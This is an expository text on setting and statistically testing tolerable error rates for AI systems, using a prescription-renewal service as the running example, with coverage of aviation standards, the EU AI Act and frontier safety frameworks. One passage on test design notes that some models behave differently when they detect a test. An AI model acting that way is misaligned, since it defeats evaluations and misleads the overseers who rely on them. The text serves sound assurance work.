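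Baselines can also move. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers compare their models with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's, and warned that risk can rise unnoticed as a result. If each new version may be 5% worse than the one before, the tenth update can leave the system 63% worse than the original. A team that uses a baseline should measure it once, before introducing the system, and record the date.

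Many people want a machine to do clearly better than a person. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people about the traffic risks they would accept. The answers implied that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran experiments in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

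These studies show what people prefer, not what would harm them least. Suppose pharmacists give 200 wrong doses a year and a service available now would give 100. If the team waits two years for a service that would give 40, patients receive 200 wrong doses that the first service would have prevented.

A margin still makes sense because the measured error rates are uncertain, and because machine errors can recur across thousands of cases and slip past checks built to catch human errors. The team should base the margin on reasons like these and shrink it as they weaken.

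A ceiling makes most sense when rejecting the system removes the risk, as with a chemical plant that nobody has built yet. Someone will still have to decide prescription requests if the renewal service is rejected, so the pharmacists' record is the better guide there. If the pharmacists' errors put four patients a year in hospital and the service's errors would put two there, rejecting the service for exceeding a ceiling of one would mean two more hospitalizations a year among the patients the ceiling was meant to protect.

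### Who gains and who bears the errors

Totals and averages don't show who gets hurt. Suppose the renewal service has one grave failure a year, the most its budget allows, but it always happens to someone on a blood thinner, and these patients make 2,000 of the 200,000 yearly requests. Their rate is 1 in 2,000, a hundred times the limit. The team therefore needs a limit for each group that might do worse than average, as well as one for all patients.

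The Dutch rules for hazardous sites work this way. They limit the total risk with the F-N line described above, and separately limit the yearly risk of death at any one location. TU Delft gives the second limit as 1 in a million for new houses and schools. Someone exposed to that risk for life would lose about a day of life expectancy.

How much risk people accept also depends on whether they chose it and what they get from it. The flood committee proposed limits on an individual's yearly risk of death that vary with both:

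| Activity | Chosen? | Benefit to the person at risk | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | Yes | Direct | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | Yes | Direct | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | Neutral | Direct | 1 in 10,000 |
| Living where floods occur | No | Some | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory | No | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The committee based these figures on accident statistics, assuming that the risks people live with are roughly the risks society accepts. That assumption is doubtful, since people may live near a factory because they can't afford to move or because nobody told them about the danger. The general pattern is still a sensible guide: those who impose a risk on others for their own benefit should meet a stricter limit.

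The tolerable error rate for an AI system depends on how the organisation uses it. A patient who chooses the renewal service because it is quick, and can ask for a pharmacist instead, has accepted some risk in return for a benefit. If the health insurer makes everyone use the service to save money, the patient is closer to the factory's neighbour, who did not choose the risk. The tolerable error rate should be lower in the second case, even if the actual rate is the same.

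Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle under which a new risk may be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. A service that prevents five hospital stays among young patients and causes three among old ones satisfies this principle, but the team should still have to justify the trade-off to the old patients.

### How aviation and industry write the numbers down

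Aviation has the clearest published limits. The FAA issued the current guidance alongside a rule in the Federal Register (2024). It sorts failures into grades and gives the highest average probability per flight hour for each:

| Grade | Example of the effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
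| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter, just as in the renewal example.

JAA's *AMJ 25.1309* explains how the former European aviation regulators arrived at the figure of one in a billion. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of such accidents. That made one accident in 10 million hours a reasonable limit for all systems together. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, dividing the limit among them gives one in a billion hours for each.

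Aviation's best-known ceiling began as a baseline. People often forget the last step, which is to divide the limit among the possible failures, and it applies to AI systems too. The renewal team's limit of 1 in 200,000 covers all grave failures combined. If the team lists ten failures that could put a patient in hospital and divides the limit equally, each gets a limit of 1 in 2 million.

The same problem arises between organisations. If 50 companies each run a renewal service with a limit of one hospital stay a year, together they allow 50 a year across the country. No company would see this total in its own calculation, so a regulator has to set a national limit. The Dutch flood committee likewise proposed a limit for the whole country, which engineers would then divide among individual sites.

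The FAA treats its numbers as guidelines. Meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design is safe, and engineers must also use judgment.

Other industries often use safety integrity levels (SILs), from an international standard for electronic safety systems called IEC 61508. They apply to a safety function, such as shutting down a machine when it overheats. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the ranges:

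| Level | Failures per use, for functions needed only occasionally | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

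The choice of unit greatly affects how strict a limit appears. The renewal team's grave limit, 1 in 200,000 requests, looks stricter than SIL 4 in the column for occasional use. But the service handles about 23 requests an hour, day and night, so the other column fits it better. Measured per hour, the limit is about one grave failure in 8,800 hours, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. Anyone who advertises an AI system with a SIL should say which column it came from.

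It is doubtful whether such a label can apply to an AI model at all. Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the standard sets numerical limits for complete safety functions, including hardware, but no explicit ones for software by itself. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, also does not convert its software levels into failure rates. Daniels and Tudor defend this choice, arguing that software doesn't wear out like a metal part and that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur.

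That is a strong objection to treating an estimated rate as a fixed property of a program, but a weaker one to setting a limit. The renewal team doesn't know which patients will ask next or which requests will trigger a flaw, but it still has to decide how many wrong doses it would accept. Whether anyone can show that a system meets a very low limit is a separate problem.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* describes four classes:

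- *Unacceptable risk*: banned uses, such as social scoring and apps that make fake nude pictures of real people
- *High risk*: uses such as transport, recruitment and deciding on loans, which carry the heaviest duties
- *Limited risk*: uses such as chatbots, where providers must be open about the use of AI
- *Minimal risk*: uses such as spam filters and video games, which the Act leaves alone

These classes are closer to severity grades than to tolerable error rates. A recruitment system that gets one decision in 100 wrong is in the same class as a system that gets one in 10,000 wrong. This is reasonable for a law that covers thousands of different products, but a company still has to set its own limits. The classes are also coarse. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every system used in education or employment counts as high-risk.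 A renewal service's class would probably depend on whether the law treats it as a medical device.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may describe their products so that they fall into a lower risk class. General-purpose models make this easier because the same model can filter spam and screen job applicants.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The current dates, from the European Commission and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, are as follows:

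| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| December 2026 | The added ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products that already have EU safety rules |

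The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that obligations for providers of general-purpose models already apply.

### Developers of the most capable models

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models worry about harms with little or no track record, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Several have published safety frameworks for managing such risks. These mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when AI lets the company develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

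*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. None of the companies stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. For example, xAI and OpenAI described severity but not the probability they would tolerate. xAI drew a line at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

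The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They measure how the frameworks compare with an ideal that the reviewers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped develop. SaferAI also contributed to one of the frameworks, G42's. The finding about probabilities depends much less on the reviewers' judgment. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues similarly found that developers most often use capabilities as a stand-in for risk.

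The companies' main reason is that the science is immature. Cohere left out some risks because studies of their likelihood "are limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind attached no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and called those thresholds exploratory. Meta said it hoped publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

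A company can decide the highest risk of catastrophe it would accept from a model, and state that limit, without knowing the actual risk. Nobody has a reliable count from which to estimate the chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe, and a precise estimate could give false confidence. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state a limit still sets one through the precautions it chooses, but outsiders can't examine that limit or see when it loosens.

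Capability thresholds also cover only one part of the formula, the harm a model could do. They leave out how many people will use it, how often its safeguards will fail and how many users want to cause harm. The expected harm from a model available to 500 vetted researchers is very different from that of the same model available to 100 million people, even though its capabilities are the same.

Some frameworks use a competitor as the baseline. At the time of the review, Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI's framework also let the company judge its safeguards against what competitors were doing. When several companies have such clauses, one company's lapse can lower the standard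 for all of them.

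## Estimating the error rate by counting test cases

The renewal team now has a limit for each grade of failure and has to find out whether the service meets it. To do this, the team estimates the *residual error rate*, the rate that remains after the developers have finished testing and repairing. The team can't know this rate exactly, so it tries the service on a sample of requests, counts the failures and works out which rates are compatible with the count.

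The simplest estimate of the error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of test cases, but it is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose the service gives a wrong dose to 1 patient in 2,000 and the team tests it on 1,400 requests. About half the time, the test will show no wrong doses, and the team would estimate the error rate as zero. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, call such an estimate dangerously optimistic. For deciding whether to accept a system, they prefer an *upper bound*, the highest error rate compatible with the test results.

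### Tests without failures

Suppose every request has the same probability *p* of failing, and one result does not affect another. A single request then passes with probability 1 − *p*, two in a row with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Statisticians call this the binomial model. It can apply to software, even though software doesn't itself fail at random, because the randomness comes from the inputs, as Parnas (2005) explained in a set of lecture slides, *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*. A program may fail every time it meets a certain kind of request, but nobody knows when the next such request will arrive. If the team draws its test requests at random from those the service will handle, *p* is the share of the service's requests that trigger a failure. This largely answers Daniels and Tudor's objection to failure rates for software. Some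 AI systems also answer the same request differently on different tries, and *p* then averages over the tries as well.

To find the upper bound after *n* clean cases, the team looks for the error rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is almost exactly −*p*, so

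*n* ≈ 3/*p*, or equivalently *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if a system makes no errors in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 300 cases without an error, for example, the bound is 1 in 100. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to Hanley. A surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 5%. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples the bound is slightly too high. After 10 cases without an error, the rule gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

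*Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) helped bring this way of thinking to programs that people's lives depend on. Parnas's later slides show why intuition is a bad guide to how many tests to run. If a program has to fail no more than once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 clean tests are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a program that fails exactly that often passes 1,000 tests in a row 37% of the time. It passes 5,000 in a row less than 1% of the time.

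*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) added formulas that also use what the testers know about the inputs and what they assumed about the program beforehand. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) places both papers in a "statistical" school, in contrast to a "perfectionist" one. Perfectionists look for evidence that a program has no defects at all, from inspections, good working methods and mathematical proofs. Their approach can work for a program that compares one sensor reading with a threshold, but not for a job that nobody can specify completely, so a buyer of an AI system has to count failures.

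### What 95% confidence means

If the team tests 6,000 requests and finds no wrong doses, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. This means that if the rate were 1 in 2,000 or higher, the team would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no wrong doses. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 2,000.

The two statements sound alike, and even specialists mix them up. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe 95% confidence as more than a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, although Littlewood had co-written the manual that warns against this reading.

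The difference can be large. Suppose suppliers offer 100 versions of the service. Ninety are poor, with a wrong-dose rate just over 1 in 2,000, and ten are good, with a rate of 1 in 20,000. The team tests each version on 6,000 requests. Four or five of the poor versions pass by luck, along with about seven of the good ones. So more than a third of the passing versions are poor, even though each passed at 95% confidence. If 90 versions were good and 10 poor, fewer than 1 in 100 of the passing versions would be poor.

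The same test result should reassure a buyer less when there was already reason for doubt. Strigini and Littlewood compare a small, thoroughly inspected program from a competent team with a large one from a company notorious for poor quality. A fixed confidence level requires the same number of tests for both, which they rightly consider a mistake. Bayesian methods correct this by starting from an explicit estimate of how likely each error rate was before the test. A team that doesn't use them can still require a higher confidence level where it has more doubts.

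The bound is not an estimate of the error rate either. From the same 6,000 clean cases, the team could report any of these:

| Confidence | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8,700 |
| 95% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,300 |

A supplier could exploit this. After only 100 clean cases, it could truthfully claim a wrong-dose rate below 1 in 2,000, at 5% confidence. Strigini and Littlewood therefore advise customer and supplier to agree on the confidence level, or the number of tests, beforehand. They admit that any level is arbitrary. Raising it from 95% to 99% makes the test only about half as long again, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, whereas lowering the tolerable rate tenfold makes the test ten times as long.

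### Testing the renewal service

The rule of three gives these sizes for clean tests of the renewal service:

| Grade | Tolerable rate | Clean cases needed | Time in which the live service handles that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 20 | 60 | Under 3 hours |
| Serious | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 11 days |
| Grave | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 3 years |

Someone also has to judge every case. If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each, 6,000 cases take 500 hours, which the team can manage. It can't manage 600,000 cases, which would take 50,000 hours, or around 30 years for one person.

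A single test of 6,000 requests is enough to check the first two grades. The service passes both if the team finds no wrong doses and no more than about 270 needless referrals, which are minor failures. A service exactly at the 5% limit for minor failures would make about 300 needless referrals, and has less than a 5% chance of making 270 or fewer.

The 6,000 test requests cannot show that the system meets the limit for grave failures, which is one hospital stay a year. Even if none of the requests would have put a patient in hospital, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 2,000, the same as for wrong doses, so there could be as many as 100 hospital stays a year.

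The team could apply its earlier estimate of one hospital stay per 100 wrong doses to the bound on wrong doses. This would give a bound of 1 in 200,000 on hospital stays caused by wrong doses. But the 6,000 cases did not test that estimate, and it leaves out hospital stays with other causes.

### Tests with some failures

Suppose the team finds one wrong dose in 6,000 requests. It can still calculate an upper bound by asking at which error rate a result this good, meaning one failure or none, would have had a 5% chance. If *m* = *np* is the number of failures to expect, and failures are rare, the chance of no failures is about e^(−*m*) and the chance of exactly one is about *m*e^(−*m*). The team therefore solves

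e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.05

The answer is *m* ≈ 4.7, so the upper bound is 4.7/*n*. For two failures, the bracket also includes *m*²/2, and the bound is 6.3/*n*. For three, it includes *m*³/6 as well, and the bound is 7.8/*n*.

One wrong dose in 6,000 gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,270, which is above the limit of 1 in 2,000. The service may still meet the limit, since the simple estimate is 1 in 6,000, but the test hasn't shown that it does. To support the limit with one failure, the team would have needed 9,500 cases.

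The simple estimate also becomes more precise as failures accumulate, so the bound gets closer to it. The bound is 2.6 times the estimate with 3 failures, 1.7 times with 10, and 1.2 times with 100.

### Rejecting a good system

Requiring a test with no wrong doses protects patients from a bad service, but it often rejects a good one. A service that gives a wrong dose to 1 patient in 4,000, half the tolerable rate, makes 1.5 such mistakes on average in 6,000 requests. Its chance of making none is e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so the team would reject it about 78% of the time. Even a service with a tenth of the tolerable rate passes only about 74% of the time.

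The 60-case test for minor failures is just as harsh. The cautious service described earlier refers 3% of patients needlessly, well within the 5% limit, but it would have only a 16% chance of handling 60 requests without a needless referral.

Rejecting a good service can hurt patients if the people it would have replaced make more mistakes. It also encourages bad habits, because a developer who knows the service is good will be tempted to explain away a failed test or run it again.

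The remedy is a longer test that allows some failures. Each test in this table gives a service exactly at the limit of 1 in 2,000 a 5% chance of passing:

| Wrong doses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 34,000 | 77% | Over 99% |

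All four tests protect patients equally well against a service at the limit. The longer ones are better at recognising a good service.

To choose among these tests, the team needs to estimate the real error rate, perhaps from a small trial. If the developers expect a tenth of the limit, 9,500 cases with one failure allowed will probably be enough. If they expect half the limit, they should plan for 34,000 cases or improve the service first. Money spent on improvement may save more in testing, because a much better service needs far fewer test cases.

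### The stop-sign example

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work out a larger test of this kind for a car that has to recognise stop signs. The program fails when it misses a stop sign without warning that it is unsure. It may fail on at most 2 signs in 1,000, and the test has to show this with 99.99% confidence.

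The imagined test uses 100,000 images, all containing a stop sign, because a picture without one cannot reveal a missed sign. A program exactly at the target would miss 200 signs on average, typically give or take about 14 by chance. To keep the chance of accepting such a program down to 1 in 10,000, the testers must require fewer than 149 misses. A program that misses 160 signs therefore fails, although its observed rate of 1.6 in 1,000 is better than the target of 2 in 1,000.

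A test that allows no misses would need only about 4,600 images for the same target and confidence. But a program that misses 1 sign in 1,000, half the target rate, would pass that test only 1% of the time. With 100,000 images it would almost certainly pass, since it would miss about 100. The extra 95,000 images therefore let the testers recognise a good program, but add no protection against one at the target rate.

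Even the large test can fail a program that meets the target. One that misses 1.5 signs in 1,000, for example, would miss about 150 signs in the test and fail slightly more often than not. The calculation also assumes that the images are a fair sample of the stop signs the car will encounter.

### The case for demanding a clean test

Ivrissimtzis, Houliston and colleagues (2024) argue in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* that some tests should allow no failures. Their example is a shop till that estimates customers' ages from pictures, so that staff check only people who might be too young to buy alcohol. Treating a minor as an adult breaks the law, while challenging an adult only takes up staff time. The developers therefore adjust the program until it catches every minor in the test, then measure how many adults it lets through without a check.

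The researchers tried this with simulated ages, using 60, 600 and 1,500 minors. By the rule of three, the last two sizes correspond to upper bounds of 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 on the share of minors who get through. The results were as follows:

| Minors in the test | Estimated age below which staff must check | Adults who need no check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23.4 | 82% |
| 600 | 26.9 | 71% |
| 1,500 | 25.1 | 77% |

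A single outlying estimate made the cut-off for 600 minors higher than the one for 1,500. The usual complaint about clean tests is that one odd case can decide the outcome in this way.

The researchers reply that allowing failures conflates two reasons for doing so. A tester may accept a few missed minors in exchange for fewer false alarms, or may not trust some of the pictures. A clean test on carefully chosen pictures removes the second reason. They have a point, but a team can investigate every failure and still allow a few, provided it sets the number in advance and doesn't discard failures it considers unfair.

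They also warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the results could make a program look more reliable than it is, but the 95% guarantee still holds for a single cut-off and independent cases. There is some estimated age that exactly 5% of all minors exceed, and the cut-off is too low only if none of the 60 minors in the test exceeds that age, which has a probability of 0.95^60, or about 5%. The guarantee would not hold if the developers also used the results to choose among several programs.

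For the renewal service, requiring a test with no failures makes most sense when the failures are grave. Few people would release the service after watching it make a decision that would have put someone in hospital, even if the result were statistically acceptable. Requiring a test with no needless referrals only rejects good services.

### Stopping early or carrying on

Testers usually look at the results before a test ends. If the service gives three wrong doses in the first 500 of 9,500 requests, finishing the test wastes time, and rejecting the service early does patients no harm.

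Extending a test in the hope of a pass, however, makes it easier for an unsafe service to pass. Suppose the team plans 6,000 cases, finds one wrong dose, extends the test to 9,500, finds another and extends it to 12,600. Each of these sizes is correct for a test planned that way from the start, but extending the test gives a service exactly at the limit several chances to pass. With up to three extensions, that service passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the whole test raises the chance even more. If a service at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, it is more likely than not to pass at least one of 14 separate tests.

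A *sequential test* is designed to account for repeated looks at the results. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The team chooses a bad error rate and a good one, and after each case compares how likely the results so far would be under each. The team stops testing when the evidence favours one rate strongly enough.

Take 1 in 2,000 as the bad rate and 1 in 20,000 as the good one, and accept about a 5% risk of passing the bad service and a 10% risk of rejecting the good one. The good service is ten times less likely to produce a wrong dose, so each wrong dose counts tenfold against it. Each correct decision counts slightly in its favour. The rule then works out roughly as follows:

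- *Pass* the service after 6,400 cases without a wrong dose. Each wrong dose adds 5,100 cases to this number.
- *Reject* it if the first wrong dose comes within about 110 cases, the second within 5,200 or the third within 10,300, with 5,100 more cases for each later one.
- *Continue* otherwise.

A service at the bad rate has about a three-in-four chance of being rejected within the first 5,200 cases. A service with no wrong doses passes after 6,400 cases, compared with 9,500 under the fixed test that allows one failure. But nobody knows in advance how long the test will take, which makes it hard to budget for the pharmacists who judge the cases.

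### Comparing the service with the baseline

A team may want to know whether the service makes fewer errors than the pharmacists, rather than whether it meets a fixed limit. This takes more cases because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the pharmacists give a wrong dose once in 1,000 requests and the service once in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence, the team needs about 37,000 requests handled by each, or 74,000 in all. If the team already knew the pharmacists' rate exactly, about 19,000 requests to the service would be enough.

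The rule of three can mislead when it is used to compare error rates. If the pharmacists made 2 mistakes in 2,000 requests and the service made none in 1,000, the pharmacists' observed rate would be 1 in 1,000 and the service's upper bound would be 3 in 1,000. Someone comparing those two figures might conclude that the service could be three times as bad. But the pharmacists' upper bound would be 6.3 in 2,000, about the same as the service's. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. Comparing two upper bounds can also mislead, because if one service has 100 clean cases and another has 1,000, their bounds differ tenfold only because the tests differ in size.

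Giving the pharmacists and the service the same requests usually helps, because the team can then ignore the cases that both got right or both got wrong and look at those that only one got wrong. Suppose that in 20,000 shared requests, the pharmacists alone gave 15 wrong doses and the service alone gave 5. If the two were equally good, each of these 20 mistakes would be equally likely to come from either, and the chance of the service making 5 or fewer would be about 2%. The team therefore has good evidence that the service gives fewer wrong doses. It has no such evidence about hospital stays, which it would need to count separately.

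### Why a repair restarts the count

When a test reveals a wrong dose, the developers will want to correct the cause. After that, the earlier test cases were run on a version of the service that no longer exists. Strigini and Littlewood note that, for safety-critical software, evaluators may have to treat the program after its last repair as a new one. The argument is stronger for a trained model than for ordinary code. A programmer who corrects one line can often tell what else it affects, but retraining can change the model's answer to any request.

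*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely when sensors showed a problem. The reactor's owner offered to demonstrate that the software failed at most once in 1,000 demands. This target was modest because the reactor had several other lines of defence, most notably a simple backup system that used no software. Where demands are rare, software that meets even this target has a good chance of never failing. In an example from Bertolino and Strigini, a nuclear plant makes two demands a year for 30 years, so software that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 94% chance of no failures over that period.

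The reactor's owner had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and the plan was to run 5,000 of them without a failure. At 99% confidence, 4,603 would have been enough. If testers could have left a fault in place, 6,636 demands with one failure would have supported the same claim. But the regulator would not accept software with a known fault. It required a repair and then a repeat of the whole failure-free test, with no credit for the software's earlier performance.

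Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the count after a failure can be too lenient, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. If the software fails on its 1,000th demand and the repair makes no real difference, the combined record needs about 5,600 more clean demands to support the claim, not the 4,603 that a plain restart requires. The plain restart requires too few demands whenever the failure comes within roughly the first 2,000. Even a repair that works may not help much, because the fault it removes may have caused only a tiny share of the failures.

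A team that restarts the count after each failure will also pass eventually, even if its repairs don't work. Suppose the renewal service gives a wrong dose to exactly 1 patient in 2,000, and none of the developers' repairs changes that rate. The service will still get through 6,000 cases in a row without an error by luck, after about 38,000 cases on average.

Littlewood and Wright proposed that after each failed test, the next one should be longer. Under the rule they preferred, testing had to show a high probability that the software would handle a stated number of future demands without failing. If the software failed on the last demand of the first test, it would have to complete a slightly longer second test without a failure. They conceded that even this rule is not fully cautious, because it doesn't account for the possibility that a repair makes the software worse.

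These rules suit faults that someone can find and remove, but many AI failures have no such fault behind them. If the renewal service misjudges one patient whose situation has changed, the only fix may be to retrain the whole model, which could cause new mistakes elsewhere. If a test allows one wrong dose and the team finds one after 5,000 requests, it can leave the service alone and finish the remaining 4,500. If it repairs the service instead, it needs at least 6,000 new requests, none of which the developers used for the repair. It should also keep the results of every earlier test, so that whoever approves the service can see how many attempts preceded the one that passed.

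## When the count of test failures misleads

If the renewal service handles 6,000 test requests without a wrong dose, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 on the rate of wrong doses. This bound holds only if the test requests are a random sample of the ones the service will handle, the results are independent, and whoever judges them notices every wrong dose. Real tests never quite meet these conditions. Some departures barely change the bound and others make it worthless, so the team has to estimate the size of each.

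### Test cases unlike real use

A system's *operational profile* is a list of the kinds of case it will meet, with how often each occurs. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that each case must be as likely to turn up in the test as in real operation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and Germany has about three dogs for every four cats. Two testers who each choose 1,000 pictures can get very different results:

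| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Germany's actual mix | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Neither tester miscounted. Both could have arrived at 90.7% by *reweighting*, which means measuring the error rate for each kind of case and averaging the rates according to how common each kind is in use:

Error rate in use = (share of dogs × error rate for dogs) + (share of cats × error rate for cats)

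Suppose 10% of the renewal service's requests come from patients whose treatment changed recently. The service gets 1 in 200 of these wrong, but only 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Its overall rate of wrong doses is about 1 in 1,700, which is over the limit. But the team took its test requests from patients with complete records, and only 5% of those patients had a recent change. In that test the expected rate is 1 in 2,900, which looks acceptable.

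Reweighting corrects the estimate but can't make up for testing too few requests of some kind. Even if all 6,000 test requests were handled correctly, only 300 of them involved a recent change, so the error rate for such requests could be as high as 1%. Since they make up 10% of real requests, they alone could cause a wrong dose in 1 request in 1,000. That bound is twice what it would be if the test had included 600 of them, matching their share of real use. If some kind of request were ten times rarer in the test than in use, the bound would be ten times as high as in a test that matched real use.

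A test with no failures provides no evidence about kinds of requests that it leaves out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about tests in which people try to get harmful answers from AI models. All the failures could lie among requests that are rare in the test but common in use, so testers need a reason to believe that the test requests resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and 0.06 against the real queries. The lower score doesn't make them bad tests, because the queries came from ordinary users and the test designers wanted to imitate attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

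A test can also make a system look worse than it is, as *Humanity's First Exam* does with its deliberately tricky questions.

The renewal team can easily fix this by drawing its test requests at random from those the pharmacists received last year. It should also send them in the same form as live requests, since Kaur notes that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Developers of driverless trains have no such register. Wiesbrock suggests that they list the tracks, signals and weather a train may meet, estimate how common each is and how they depend on each other, then have a program generate test cases in those proportions. Ideally, they would keep dividing the cases into groups until all the cases in each group were equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough profile is better than none. *A causal model of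 safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adds that nobody can perfectly describe the situations a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. A rough profile is enough to correct a mistake like the dog and cat testers', but not to support a claim of one failure in 100 million.

### Related cases

Suppose the 6,000 test requests came from only 300 patients, with 20 requests each. If the service misreads a patient's record, it will probably make the same mistake in several of that patient's requests. The expected error rate doesn't change, but the test contains less information than one with 6,000 different patients.

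Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to programs that classify several texts by the same person:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is the correlation within groups, meaning the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 6,000 requests are equivalent to about 2,070 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1 in 690 rather than 1 in 2,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group of perfectly correlated test questions counts as a single observation. Likewise, if ρ were 1, each patient would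 count as a single observation, and the bound would be 1 in 100.

Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the usual formula gives only an approximation, and prefers a "beta-binomial" model, which lets the error rate vary between groups. For the 300 patients, that model gives a bound of about 1 in 1,090. The approximation is too pessimistic here, but neither figure meets the limit of 1 in 2,000.

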